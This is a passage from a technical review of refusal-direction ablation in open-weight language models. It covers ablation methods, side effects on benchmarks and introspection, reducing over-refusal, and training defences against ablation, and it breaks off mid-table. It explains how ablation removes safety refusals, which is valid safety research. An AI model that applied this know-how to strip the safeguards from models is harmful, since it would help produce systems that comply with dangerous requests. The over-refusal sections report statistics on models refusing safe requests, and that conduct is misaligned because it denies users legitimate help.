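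For each of these directions, the researchers removed 250 autoencoder features associated with the same group of prompts, rather than ablating the direction itself. At layer 20, removing the harm features cut refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 55 percent and left refusals of questions about the model at 100 percent. Removing the self-reference features cut refusals of questions about the model to 35 percent and refusals of harmful requests only to 95 percent.

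A language model also rated compliance from 0 to 5. The table gives the change in this rating, with 95 percent confidence intervals where available.

| Layer | Harm features removed, harmful requests | Harm features removed, questions about the model | Self-reference features removed, questions about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +0.05 | not given | +0.35 |
| 20 | +0.85 (0.30 to 1.50) | +0.05 (−0.25 to 0.35) | +0.20 (−0.15 to 0.55) |
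| 31 | +0.75 (0.15 to 1.50) | +0.65 (0.05 to 1.35) | +0.20 |

Removing the self-reference features lowered the refusal rate much more than it raised compliance. The model mostly gave softer deflections in place of formal refusals and disclosed little more.

At layer 31, removing the harm features also changed the wording of replies to harmful requests. Some first-person refusals ("I cannot provide instructions") became impersonal warnings ("This is a dangerous request"). Formal refusals fell from 100 to 75 percent of replies, while 15 percent were deflections and 10 percent were neither refusals nor deflections. The leading harm features at this layer responded to apologies and safety warnings, while those at layer 9 responded to step-by-step guides and chemical reactions.

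Adding a direction could change the wording of a refusal without ending it. When the researchers added the harmful-versus-neutral difference in means on questions about the model, matches to a list of safety language rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same length gave at most 2.16. The model still refused more than 80 percent of the questions. The list included stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects more formulaic refusals.

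The researchers considered whether the two kinds of refusal rely on separate circuits or on two detectors that feed a shared refusal stage. They favour separate circuits because the effects vary differently with depth. Yet the result at layer 31 seems to fit a shared stage better, since removing harm features there affected both kinds of refusal. The data are too limited to settle the question, because the ablation tests used only 10 to 20 prompts per category and three layers, and the interval for the crossover effect at layer 31 only just excludes zero.

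### Testing the idea of one final decision

The different accounts could be compatible if several directions represent reasons to refuse and all contribute to one later direction that determines the reply. This arrangement would fit Zhao and colleagues' separation of harmfulness from refusal. It would also fit the report in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) that steering the outputs of only some of the components before a layer reproduces the effect of removing a refusal direction at that layer's input.

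A shared direction is evidence about how models decide to refuse only if it appears before the layers that determine the wording, so tests of this idea must be restricted to those earlier layers. Some direction close to the output must make the stock refusal words more likely, whatever happened earlier.

With that restriction, adding any of the input directions should cause refusal, as it did for nearly all of the 11 categories. Removing an input direction should stop only the refusals that depend on it, while removing the shared direction should stop every kind. Removing the mixed direction came fairly close, stopping 70 to 87 percent of refusals. Refusals prompted by an instruction to decline everything fit less well, because they persisted after ablation of five directions. Either they don't depend on the shared direction, or the method used to find those five directions missed it.

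Representational independence is a bigger problem for the idea of a shared direction. If the difference in means were that direction, any ablation that stopped refusals of harmful requests would have to weaken it. Wollschläger and colleagues found directions in Gemma 2 2B whose removal reduced refusal but barely changed how strongly the difference in means was present. This is strong evidence that the difference in means is not the shared direction. A different direction could still be shared, perhaps one that forms in later layers or acts at other token positions.

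To test directly for a shared direction, a researcher would choose a candidate and record its projection on harmful requests. They would then ablate each independent direction in turn while restoring the candidate's recorded value, much as Foo and Lee did in their audio model. If refusal returned every time, the candidate would be a plausible common path. If the model still complied, the ablated direction must affect refusal in some other way, and the candidate could not be the single final decision.

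The researcher should also run the test in reverse, adding each category's direction while holding the candidate at its harmless value. If the model still refused coherently, the refusal would have bypassed the candidate. Llama-3.2-1B would be useful to include because removing one direction from it had so little effect.

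## Aggressive and conservative ablation compared

Researchers have reduced refusal by removing one direction at every layer, the same direction at only a few layers, several directions together, or small groups of neurons or features. The broader interventions can be called aggressive and the narrower ones conservative, though each term covers several independent choices about what to remove, at which layers and token positions, and how completely.

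The ablation by Arditi and colleagues was conservative in removing only one dimension out of several thousand, but aggressive in removing it completely at every layer and token.

| Choice | Conservative | Aggressive | What the aggressive version gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to remove | one direction | a subspace or a component's whole output | catches signals that one direction misses | removes unrelated information as well |
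| Where | one layer, a few tokens | every layer and token | stops later layers from restoring the signal | can't show where the signal matters |
| How completely | part of the projection | all of the projection | leaves no average difference along the direction | may leave an unusual value |

### What success and failure mean

The more an ablation removes, the less precisely a researcher can identify what refusal depended on. If removing one direction stops a model from refusing, refusal depended on something along that direction. When removing a whole attention layer has the same effect, the cause could be the loss of anything the layer supplied, possibly including the model's ability to read the request.

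When the model keeps refusing, however, a broad ablation is more informative than a narrow one. After a narrow ablation, the model may have a backup, as Llama 2 7B seemed to when the researchers ablated six attention heads. A broad ablation that leaves refusal intact rules out much more. The most informative results are therefore a narrow ablation that stops refusal and a broad ablation that fails to stop it.

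A researcher who removes many directions, say ten, should compare the result with removing the same number of random directions, because even random ablation raised the attack success rate in Qwen3 1.7B.

### Removing more dimensions

In the three-number example, ablating r = (0.6, 0, 0.8) changed the activation for an unusual harmful request to (0.8, 4, −0.6). A later layer could still detect the request from the second number, 4.

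Ablating the second coordinate as well gives (0.8, 0, −0.6), which is also what the harmful mean becomes. The request can no longer be distinguished from that mean, so the broader ablation is more complete. But if the second coordinate also encodes whether the user wants a poem or an essay, the model loses that information on every prompt, including harmless ones.

A residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so removing two or five directions leaves nearly all of it in place. The damage depends mainly on what information those directions carry. Replacing a component's whole output is riskier because the researcher hasn't selected the part related to refusal.

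### More layers and tokens

Ablating at more layers or token positions makes it harder for the model to restore the signal. A researcher could ablate only at the post-instruction tokens to test whether refusal depends on the direction there. But reply tokens can attend directly to the request, so the model might rebuild the signal from unablated positions.

However, the number of edits is a poor guide to side effects. Subtracting the difference in means at one layer did more damage than Arditi and colleagues' ablation, even though it makes far fewer edits. For a 50-token prompt and a 512-token reply in a 32-layer model, subtraction makes 562 edits, while ablation makes about 36,000 because it acts at two points in each layer.

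Arditi and colleagues compared the two by their effect on loss, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

loss = average of −log p(t) over all tokens t in the text

Here p(t) is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The researchers had each unmodified model answer 100 harmless instructions, then measured the loss of its modified versions on those answers. Averaged over the 13 models, ablation raised the loss by 0.02 and subtraction raised it by 0.31. For Llama 3 8B, the loss rose from 0.195 to 0.213 with ablation and to 0.441 with subtraction, which means a typical token's probability fell from 82 percent to 81 percent with ablation and to 64 percent with subtraction. The two interventions reduced refusal about equally.

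The three-number example suggests why, since subtraction moves the harmless mean's projection from 2 to −3, while ablation moves it only to 0. Most of the 36,000 edits are also likely to be small, because each one removes only what the model has added along r since the previous edit.

This test measures how far a model has moved from its original answers, which is not quite the same as damage. A modified model that preferred different but equally good wording would also have a higher loss. But in all 13 models, subtraction also raised the loss on ordinary web text more than ablation did, so changes in preferred wording can't be the whole explanation.

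### Partial strength and target values

A researcher can also remove only part of a projection. With strength s,

x' = x − s·r(r·x)

Full ablation has s = 1. At half strength (s = 0.5), the harmful mean's projection falls from 7 to 3.5 and the harmless mean's from 2 to 1. The table compares half-strength ablation with the other interventions.

| Intervention | Harmful mean | Harmless mean | Gap |
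|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Half-strength ablation | 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| A second half-strength pass, with nothing rewritten | 1.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Full ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full ablation, harmless average restored | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Subtracting the difference in means | 2 | −3 | 5 |

The effect of ablation depends on both its strength and the number of layers where it is applied. If the model refuses whenever the projection is above 3, it still refuses after one half-strength pass but complies after a second. After five passes the projection is 0.2, so half-strength ablation at every layer is close to full ablation if the model writes nothing back along r. If each layer writes 1 along r between passes, the projection settles near 1. Readers therefore need both the strength and the number of layers to estimate how much of the signal remained.

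Partial ablation can test whether refusal changes gradually with the signal. The researcher increases the ablation strength in steps and plots the refusal metric. Counting refusals works less well, because a model that always picks its most likely token can switch abruptly from refusing to answering while the underlying signal changes smoothly.

The methods also differ in the value they leave behind. Full ablation leaves 0, below the harmless average of 2, while Marshall and colleagues' correction moves the harmful mean to the harmless mean, (2, 1, 1). The correction is a cleaner test of whether the harmful signal causes refusal.

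It also disturbs harmless prompts less. Suppose three of them project to 1, 2 and 3. Setting all three to 0 moves them by an average of 2, while setting them to 2 moves them by an average of 0.67. More generally, for any target value,

average squared change = variance + (average − target)²

so the average is the target that changes the group least by this measure.

Restoring the average requires more measurement than setting the projection to zero, because the average depends on the layer and token position. Harmless prompts that average 2 at one layer might average 0.5 at another, and setting the projection to 2 there would add part of a refusal signal. The researcher has to measure the average at each layer and position, or intervene at only one layer, as Marshall and colleagues did.

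The choice between aggressive and conservative ablation may matter little in many transformers. In Llama-3.1-8B, Epifantsev and colleagues measured a cosine similarity to their refusal direction of about 0.03 for harmless prompts and 0.34 for harmful ones, so 0 is close to the harmless value. Marshall and colleagues reduced only one model to gibberish by leaving out the offset, and it was a recurrent network.

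### Benchmark scores after ablation

Arditi and colleagues tested all 13 models on six standard benchmarks before and after removing the refusal direction. The averages here are in percentage points and come from their figures for individual models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Average change | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | general knowledge | −0.5 | −2.0 (Qwen 7B) |
| ARC | school science | −0.3 | −1.1 (Qwen 1.8B) |
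| WinoGrande | resolving ambiguous references | −0.3 | −1.3 (Yi 34B) |
| TinyHellaSwag | choosing a sensible continuation | 0.0 | −2.5 (Llama 3 8B) |
| GSM8K | mathematical word problems | −0.8 | −6.3 (Qwen 7B) |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common falsehoods | −3.2 | −5.9 (Yi 6B) |

Outside TruthfulQA, average losses were below one point, and most individual changes were too small to distinguish from noise. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, whose GSM8K score fell from 48.1 to 41.8. Yi 34B's scores also fell significantly on MMLU and WinoGrande.

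The researchers measured these small losses using directions that had passed their filter for side effects, so a direction chosen only for its effect on refusal could do more damage.

TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the benchmark's questions are about conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. One question assumed that the government was hiding the truth about alien spacecraft. The original Llama 3 8B disputed the assumption. The ablated model answered that there was no definitive proof, but then listed reasons why a government might keep such a secret.

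*Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a study of over-refusal, reports the opposite effect from adding a refusal direction. Llama 2 7B's TruthfulQA score rose from 45.3 to 64.6 at one setting because the model declined more questions, which tends to raise scores on that benchmark. Its scores on general knowledge and reasoning got worse. TruthfulQA therefore partly measures willingness to refuse, and a lower score after ablation doesn't necessarily mean that the model knows less.

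The alien example still shows a real loss, because correcting a false assumption isn't a refusal and a user would want the model to keep doing it. The size of the loss also depends on which direction the researcher removes, as Wollschläger and colleagues showed with their optimised direction.

### What short benchmarks miss

In most of these benchmarks, the model chooses among short answers, which hides small errors that build up over a long task. Suppose ablation lowers the model's accuracy on each step from 99 to 98.5 percent. A test with one step per question shows a loss of half a percentage point. On a task that requires 100 correct steps, the success rate falls from 37 to 22 percent.

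GSM8K is the only one of the six benchmarks that requires several written steps of reasoning, and it had the largest average loss outside TruthfulQA. This fits the idea that errors accumulate across steps, but the evidence is weak because, without Qwen 7B, the average loss on GSM8K is only 0.3 points, in line with the other benchmarks.

The tests also differed from ordinary use because Arditi and colleagues followed a public leaderboard in giving models the questions without a chat template. The refusal direction comes from template tokens, so these scores could miss damage that appears only in conversation. The loss measurements on instructions and answers partly address this limitation because they did use the template.

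A model's behaviour can also change while its score stays the same. If it loses 20 correct answers and gains 20 others, its accuracy is unchanged. A researcher can check for this by comparing the two models' answers question by question.

### Collapse

Ablating one direction can at most bring the residual stream's projection onto that direction to 0. An added vector can be any length, and a long enough one will overwhelm the rest of the residual stream.

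In the July 2026 replication on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researcher added the difference in means at its natural length, and the model refused 99 of 100 harmless requests in coherent sentences. When he rescaled the direction to a much larger size, the effect was too strong, and the model filled every reply with the word "prohibited", whatever the prompt.

A likely reason is the rescaling step that the transformer applies before each attention and MLP block. For harmful prompts, the similarity of 0.34 implies that the part of the stream perpendicular to the refusal direction is about 94 percent of the vector's length (√(1 − 0.34²) ≈ 0.94). If an intervention makes the projection ten times larger, the perpendicular part falls to about 27 percent. This part contains everything else the stream records about the prompt, and after rescaling it reaches the next layer at less than a third of its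 usual size.

A phrase matcher can badly misclassify collapsed output. The twelve phrases that Arditi and colleagues used don't include "prohibited", so the output that repeats this word would count as compliance even though the intervention pushed the model towards refusal. Component ablation can cause the same error. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reported in July 2026 that removing the first attention layer, or all attention layers, produced gibberish that a phrase matcher scored as zero refusal.

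Safety classifiers can make the opposite mistake, as when Llama Guard labelled Falcon-Mamba's repetitive text unsafe.

### An effect on introspection

Benchmarks detect changes only in the abilities they cover. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that refusal ablation had a large effect on an ability that none of the six benchmarks tests.

The researchers added a vector representing a concept, such as bread, to the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B. They told the model that they might have injected a "thought", then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. They also ran trials with no injection, to count false reports. A second language model judged the replies.

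| | Original model | After refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection when there was one | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Reported it and named the concept | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| Reported an injection when there was none | 0.0% | 7.3% |

To explain this, the researchers propose that chat training teaches a model to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this denial partly depends on the refusal direction. A second experiment supports this explanation. Models fine-tuned on examples that affirmed internal states also detected more injections.

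Ablation probably changed the model's reporting threshold more than its detection ability. A model with the same internal evidence but a lower threshold for answering "yes" would also give many more correct reports and a few more false ones. The study also found that a feature inside the network that normally promotes the answer "no", and that injection suppresses, behaved in much the same way after ablation, which fits this reading.

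A greater tendency to report injections can't explain the result on its own. The base model, before chat training, reported an injection about 40 percent of the time whether or not there was one, while the ablated chat model could still distinguish the two cases.

The effect was uneven across four other models, which had 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers measured the gain in correct reports minus any gain in false ones. Across all five models, including Gemma, the best gain ranged from 14.6 to 58.2 points. These are the highest values from many combinations of layer and injection strength, so they overstate the method's typical effect. At one fixed strength, the average gain ranged from almost nothing in OLMo 3.1 32B to 32.9 points in Gemma. Removing a random direction of matched size mostly gave no gain, so general disruption is an unlikely cause.

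The ablated Gemma model also became incoherent when the researchers injected concepts more strongly, so they compared the two versions at a lower strength. Ablation seems to have made the model less tolerant of further intervention, another change that an ordinary benchmark wouldn't reveal.

A "refusal direction" can thus affect more than refusals of harmful requests. Gemma's answer of "no" may share some of the same mechanisms, though it wasn't a refusal in the usual sense. It resembles the refusals in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* in which models stressed that they were not human.

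### Reducing over-refusal

A developer might also use narrow ablation to reduce over-refusal. The test is whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

Wang and colleagues began with 128 harmless requests that sounded harmful and that the model tended to refuse. They subtracted the average activation on ordinary harmless requests from the average on these to get an over-refusal direction. They then ablated this direction in Llama 2 7B. The first row of numbers below shows results for the unmodified model.

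| Direction removed | Harmful requests answered | OR-Bench-Hard answered | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| Refusal direction | 93.0% | 100% | 93.0% |
| Over-refusal direction | 46.1% | 100% | 90.0% |
| Over-refusal direction, orthogonalised | 3.1% | 65.6% | 57.6% |

OR-Bench-Hard and this part of XSTest contain only safe requests that sound unsafe. Removing the plain over-refusal direction made the model answer nearly all of them, but also almost half of the harmful requests. The direction overlapped too much with the ordinary refusal direction.

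#### Separating the two directions

Wang and colleagues fixed this by orthogonalising the over-refusal direction, which means removing the part of it that lies along the refusal direction. If w is the over-refusal vector and r is the refusal direction from the same layer and token,

w' = w − λ·r(r·w)

With λ = 1, the new vector w' is perpendicular to r.

Suppose the alarming but harmless requests average (3.8, 3, 3.4). Subtracting the harmless mean (2, 1, 1) gives w = (1.8, 2, 2.4), which is 3r plus (0, 2, 0). Ablating w lowers the harmful mean's projection onto r from 7 to 1.7, so the model would probably stop refusing harmful requests. Fully orthogonalising w against r leaves (0, 2, 0), and ablating that direction keeps the projection at 7.

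The method's success implies that Llama 2 7B's over-refusals depended partly on something outside the refusal direction. In the example, the alarming requests project to 5 on r both before and after the final ablation. If refusal depended only on this projection at that layer, the model would refuse just as often after the ablation, but Llama 2 7B refused far less. Later layers might still convert the signal from outside the refusal direction into that direction, as in the earlier example of two perpendicular directions that interact.

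Values of λ below 1 leave some overlap. In the example, the harmful mean keeps a projection of 6.1 at λ = 0.8 and 4.7 at λ = 0.6. Wang and colleagues varied λ to adjust how the model responded to borderline requests, such as one asking how to cut the heads off fish before cooking them. With full orthogonalisation, Llama 2 7B refused. At 0.8, it said it was happy to help but advised against cutting the heads off, and at 0.6 it gave the instructions.

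The researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it opened with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so the middle reply, which advises against cutting the heads off, counts as an answer. The gains on safe requests may therefore be somewhat overstated.

#### Results on five models

The main comparison applied full orthogonalisation to five models and used a safety classifier to judge their replies to harmful requests. Each cell gives the percentage of requests answered before and after ablation.

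| Model | JailbreakBench (harmful) | OR-Bench-Hard (safe) | Hard XSTest subset (safe) | OKTest (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 5 → 5 | 60.9 → 74.2 | 56.1 → 57.6 | 61 → 66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 → 6 | 27.3 → 47.6 | 86.4 → 93.9 | 96 → 95 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3 → 5 | 14.8 → 65.6 | 13.6 → 42.4 | 59 → 65 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2 → 4 | 5.5 → 26.7 | 24.3 → 34.8 | 67 → 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5 → 5 | 4.7 → 30.5 | 40.9 → 51.5 | 67 → 66 |

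(The XSTest result for Llama 2 7B is lower here than in the first comparison, 42.4 rather than 57.6 percent.)

The models still refused most harmful requests. Across the five models, the number answered rose from 19 to 25 out of 500. On a second set of 128 harmful requests, the rate rose from 1.6 to 5.4 percent in Llama 2 7B and from 3.1 to 6.1 percent in Llama 3 8B, but fell slightly in Gemma 7B and Llama 2 70B. Each difference is only a few prompts, so a small loss of safety in some models is plausible but not certain.

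The benefit was largest on OR-Bench-Hard, which also supplied the prompts used to compute the direction. It was smaller on XSTest and nearly absent on OKTest. The direction therefore captures both some general tendency to over-refuse and features specific to OR-Bench-Hard.

Ablation had only small side effects on the models' abilities. MMLU scores fell in every model, but by at most 0.8 points. Wang and colleagues state that all such changes were below one point, but Llama 3 8B lost 1.1 points on the harder part of ARC.

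Human raters found a similar pattern for Llama 2 7B on the full XSTest set. The ablated model answered 85.2 percent of the safe prompts and none of the unsafe ones. With SCAN, an earlier method that uses a classifier to decide when to steer the model, it answered 91.8 percent and 6.5 percent. The ablation, which was the narrower intervention, left the model somewhat less helpful than SCAN did but preserved more of the refusals that developers want.

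All these harmful requests were direct. Jailbreaks would be a harder test, because a prompt that weakens the main refusal direction might leave the model relying on the signal the ablation removed.

#### Differences between models

How safely a researcher can ablate over-refusal depends on how much the two directions overlap in the model. When Wang and colleagues lowered λ in Llama 2 13B, the model answered many more safe requests but still refused nearly all harmful ones. In Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, compliance with harmful requests rose faster. The researchers suggest that heavy safety training had made the 13B model refuse so readily that many harmless requests were just over its threshold for refusal, while harmful ones were far above it.

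*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* did not orthogonalise its over-refusal direction in this way. Removing that direction stopped most refusals of harmful prompts in Qwen 7B but very few in Gemma 2 9B, so an ablation of the same size would be reckless in Qwen and fairly safe in Gemma.

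## Training models to keep refusing under ablation

The experiments so far ablated existing models. Researchers can also change how a model is trained and then ablate it. If refusal is fragile because it is concentrated in one direction, training that spreads it out should make ablation less effective. Training a model to resist ablation therefore also tests whether refusal is localised.

Developers who release a model's weights can't stop other people from editing them. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, the sharing site Hugging Face had over 6,000 models with refusal ablated, up from about 600 in 2024.

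### What spreading refusal would take

Spreading the refusal signal over more dimensions is not enough to protect it from ablation. Suppose harmless requests sit at (0, 0), every harmful request sits at (4, 4), and the model refuses if either coordinate is above 3. The signal uses two dimensions, but the difference in means is the single vector (4, 4), and ablating that direction moves every harmful request to (0, 0).

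Suppose instead that half of the harmful requests are at (8, 0) and the other half at (0, 8). The difference in means is still (4, 4), but ablating it moves the first group to (4, −4) and the second to (−4, 4). Each group keeps one coordinate above 3, so the model still refuses. The ablation fails because different requests trigger refusal in different ways. Signals at different layers or token positions could have a similar effect.

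A model can also pass an ablation test while remaining vulnerable to ablation. Training may have moved refusal to a new direction, so that removing the old one has no effect but removing the new one still stops the model from refusing. Or it may have made the direction harder to estimate, so that the researcher removes the wrong one. A good test therefore recomputes the direction on the retrained model, estimates it with several methods, and removes more than one direction.

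### Longer and more varied refusals

The simplest defence changes only the text of the refusals. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that short, formulaic refusals leave a concentrated signal. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals for 4,289 harmful prompts. Each response gave a neutral overview of the topic, explicitly refused the request, and then explained the ethical reasons for refusing. They fine-tuned three chat models on these responses and 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

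The researchers recomputed the candidate directions on each model and kept the one that reduced refusals most while leaving at least 70 percent of replies coherent. They tested the models on 550 harmful questions.

| Model | Refusals after ablation, original model | Refusals after ablation, retrained model | Coherent replies, retrained and ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 89.1% |
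| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 96.2% |

The training itself lowered MMLU scores by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. Ablating the retrained models lowered scores by about another 5 points in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the direction that ablation removed seems to have carried more general information than it did before the training. The researchers did not test over-refusal.

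The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if a judge model labelled it safe. A reply that gave the neutral overview without declining would therefore count, as could incoherent text. The results show that ablation rarely produced harmful answers, but not how often the models still refused.

Abu Shairah and colleagues attribute the result to the distance between the average activations for harmful and benign prompts, which ablation reduced less in the retrained models. This explanation doesn't fit Llama 2 7B very well. After ablation, the distance was 61.0 in the retrained model and 83.3 in the original, yet only the retrained model kept refusing.

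The experiment also lacked a model trained on the same prompts with short refusals, which would have shown whether the longer format mattered. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. When they gave Llama 2 7B extra ordinary refusal training, ablation's success rate on harmful prompts fell only from 90.4 to 73.3 percent. More refusal training alone therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

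The variety of the opening words might explain it better than the reasoning does. An extended refusal begins with the topic, so its first token differs from prompt to prompt. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* reports that more varied first tokens raised the stable rank of the activation changes in a 1-billion-parameter model, and that ablation then reduced refusals less. Stable rank measures how evenly a set of changes is spread over perpendicular directions. If the changes have strengths of 3, 1 and 1 along three directions,

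stable rank = (3² + 1² + 1²) / 3² = 1.2

With equal strengths it would be 3. The paper concludes that varied refusals alone are unlikely to be a complete defence. Comparing short refusals with varied openings to long ones that all begin the same way would separate the two explanations.

### Practising without the direction

Another approach ablates the refusal direction during training and rewards the model for refusing anyway. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) introduced a version called ReFAT in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They had found that four kinds of jailbreak shift a model's activations away from the refusal direction, much as ablation does. Resetting the projection onto that direction to its usual value for harmful prompts blocked most of these jailbreaks. However, raising the projection can make a model refuse harmless requests too,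 so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that the jailbreaks work through that shift.

For each harmful request x with a refusal y, and each harmless request u with a helpful answer v, training minimises

loss = −q·log P(y | x, direction removed) − (1 − q)·log P(y | x) − log P(v | u)

where q is the chance of removing the direction on a harmful request. The direction changes as the weights change, so the researchers recomputed it every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. This took about 50 percent more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning. An older method that searches for new jailbreaks during training took over 2,500 times as many.

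DeepRefusal, the method of Xie and colleagues, computes one refusal direction before training and keeps it fixed. During training, it ablates this direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens. In some examples, the reply also starts with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model is trained to refuse from that point.

The table shows how often ablation led to harmful answers before and after each kind of training.

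| Training method | Model | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFAT | Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 10.4% |
| ReFAT | Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 21.1% |
| ReFAT | Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 18.8% |
| DeepRefusal | Llama 3 8B | 92.5% | 0.2% |
| DeepRefusal | Llama 2 7B | 90.4% | 36.9% |
| DeepRefusal | Gemma 7B | 78.9% | 0.0% |

The two methods can't be compared directly, because the groups used different prompts, judges and forms of ablation. Even for the same unmodified Llama 3 8B, one group measured 53.3 percent and the other 92.5 percent.

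The effect is large within each study. Llama 3 8B trained with ReFAT gave harmful answers to 7.6 percent of requests without any attack, and ablation raised that rate by less than three percentage points. Ordinary refusal training on the same data left the rate under ablation at 50.8 percent. The difference therefore came from training the model to refuse while the refusal direction was removed.

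ReFAT also changed where in the reply the refusal appeared. When Yu and colleagues ablated the direction, one reply from the retrained Llama opened with "The old 'don't do this' alert!" before declining. A score based on the first token would probably miss that refusal.

#### How much ablation the training needs

DeepRefusal selects each layer, and independently each token, with probability p. It ablates only where both the layer and the token are selected, so the share of positions ablated is p². Xie and colleagues varied p in Llama 3 8B.

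| p | Share of positions ablated in training | Harmful answers under ablation | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

(At p = 0.5, the main experiment gave 0.2 percent instead of 3.3.)

Training with up to 9 percent of positions ablated taught the model almost nothing, while ablating 25 percent nearly eliminated harmful answers. Sparse ablation probably lets later layers write the refusal direction back, so the model can keep using it. More frequent ablation makes that unreliable, so the model has to learn another way to refuse. But over-refusal also rose, from 20 to almost 50 percent over the whole range of ablation rates.

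### Whether refusal moved

Xie and colleagues tested each retrained model by ablating either the original model's refusal direction or one recomputed after training. In Llama 2 7B, ablating the old direction produced no harmful answers, so testing it alone would have made the defence look perfect. Ablating the new direction produced harmful answers for 36.9 percent of prompts. Part of the refusal mechanism had evidently moved to a direction that the usual procedure could find again.

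The training worked better on Llama 3 8B. Ablating the recomputed direction had almost no effect, and neither did ablating directions found in three other ways, including one perpendicular to the difference in means and one chosen for representational independence. Before the training, those two had worked on 90.6 and 46.8 percent of prompts, respectively. The retrained model's refusals must depend on something none of these methods captured, though it could be a single direction they all missed.

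In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) tried to force refusal to spread across multiple directions. In each of ten training rounds, they searched for a new refusal direction, ablated it together with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse without any of them. They compared this with a version that ablated only the newest direction each round.

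Both versions of Llama 3 8B ended up with five directions that clearly increased refusal when added to harmless requests. Removing all ten directions raised harmful answers from 0 to 97 percent in the version trained with one direction ablated at a time, but only to 1 percent in the version trained with the directions ablated jointly.

This comparison distinguishes a model with several directions that can cause refusal from one with independent routes to refusal. The one-at-a-time version could reuse an old direction whenever the newest was removed. An experiment that only added its directions would have made them look redundant.

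The model was trained to refuse without exactly those ten directions, which makes the figure of 1 percent less surprising, and the figure doesn't rule out an eleventh direction. The last five directions were also almost absent from the model's activations, even on harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds pushed refusal into a form that a single direction doesn't describe, such as a nonlinear one. If so, the training first spread refusal across more directions and then changed it in a way the measurement couldn't detect.

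### Making the direction hard to find

*INSEP* aims at the measurement itself. The method trains a model so that harmful and harmless prompts look alike along the difference in means, while keeping its original refusals and answers. It reduces a quantity that compares the gap between the two groups with the variation within them. For projections onto the difference-in-means direction,

separability = (harmful mean − harmless mean)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

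In the earlier three-number example, the means project to 7 and 2. If both variances are 1, the separability is 25/2, or 12.5. If training moved the projected means to 4.5 and 4, the separability would fall to 0.125, and ablating the direction would remove almost nothing that distinguishes the two groups.

The model must still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it could not refuse selectively. The training reduces separability only at the last token of the prompt, so the information might remain at other positions, or in a form that doesn't show up in averages. Low separability is therefore weak evidence of how many routes to refusal the model has.

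Decoys are the clearest example of a defence that targets the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) describes a way to edit the weights of a finished model without further training. According to the summary in *INSEP*, the edit adds a strong false signal, so that an attacker ablates the decoy and leaves refusal in place. If the method works as intended, the original mechanism remains as concentrated as before, and an attacker who recognised the decoy could ignore it and look for that mechanism.

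*INSEP* also found defences that seemed to work because they had damaged the model. With one defence, Gemma 2 2B scored 0.007 for harm on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 17 percent of its replies addressed the question. With another, Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.003 but refused 86 percent of harmless requests.

### Retests by other groups

ReFAT has not performed well outside the original study. *INSEP* retrained it and five other defences on eight models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average harm score after ablating the difference-in-means direction was 0.80 for the undefended model, 0.73 with ReFAT and 0.05 with the paper's own defence. A combined score for safety, reply quality and general knowledge averaged 0.47 for the undefended models, 0.39 with ReFAT and 0.80 with the paper's defence.

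The researchers designed both the winning method and the combined score, so the method's first place needs confirmation. They had less reason to make ReFAT look worse than no defence. But they trained ReFAT themselves at its published settings, mostly on models that Yu and colleagues had not used, and those settings may have suited the models badly.

Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because they could not reliably reproduce its results. Xie and colleagues tried recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does, but ablation still worked on 75.8 percent of prompts in Llama 3 8B. Something else may have gone wrong in that run, because the model also failed when its reply began with harmful text, and training on the same data without ablation had largely prevented that failure.

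The main doubt about DeepRefusal is whether it increases over-refusal. Xie and colleagues state that it does not do so significantly, but they compare DeepRefusal only with other defences and give no figure for the original models. Coalson and Hong tested both the original models and the DeepRefusal versions on 50 harmless XSTest prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model answered.

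| Model | Original | DeepRefusal | Coalson and Hong's method |
|---|---|---|---|
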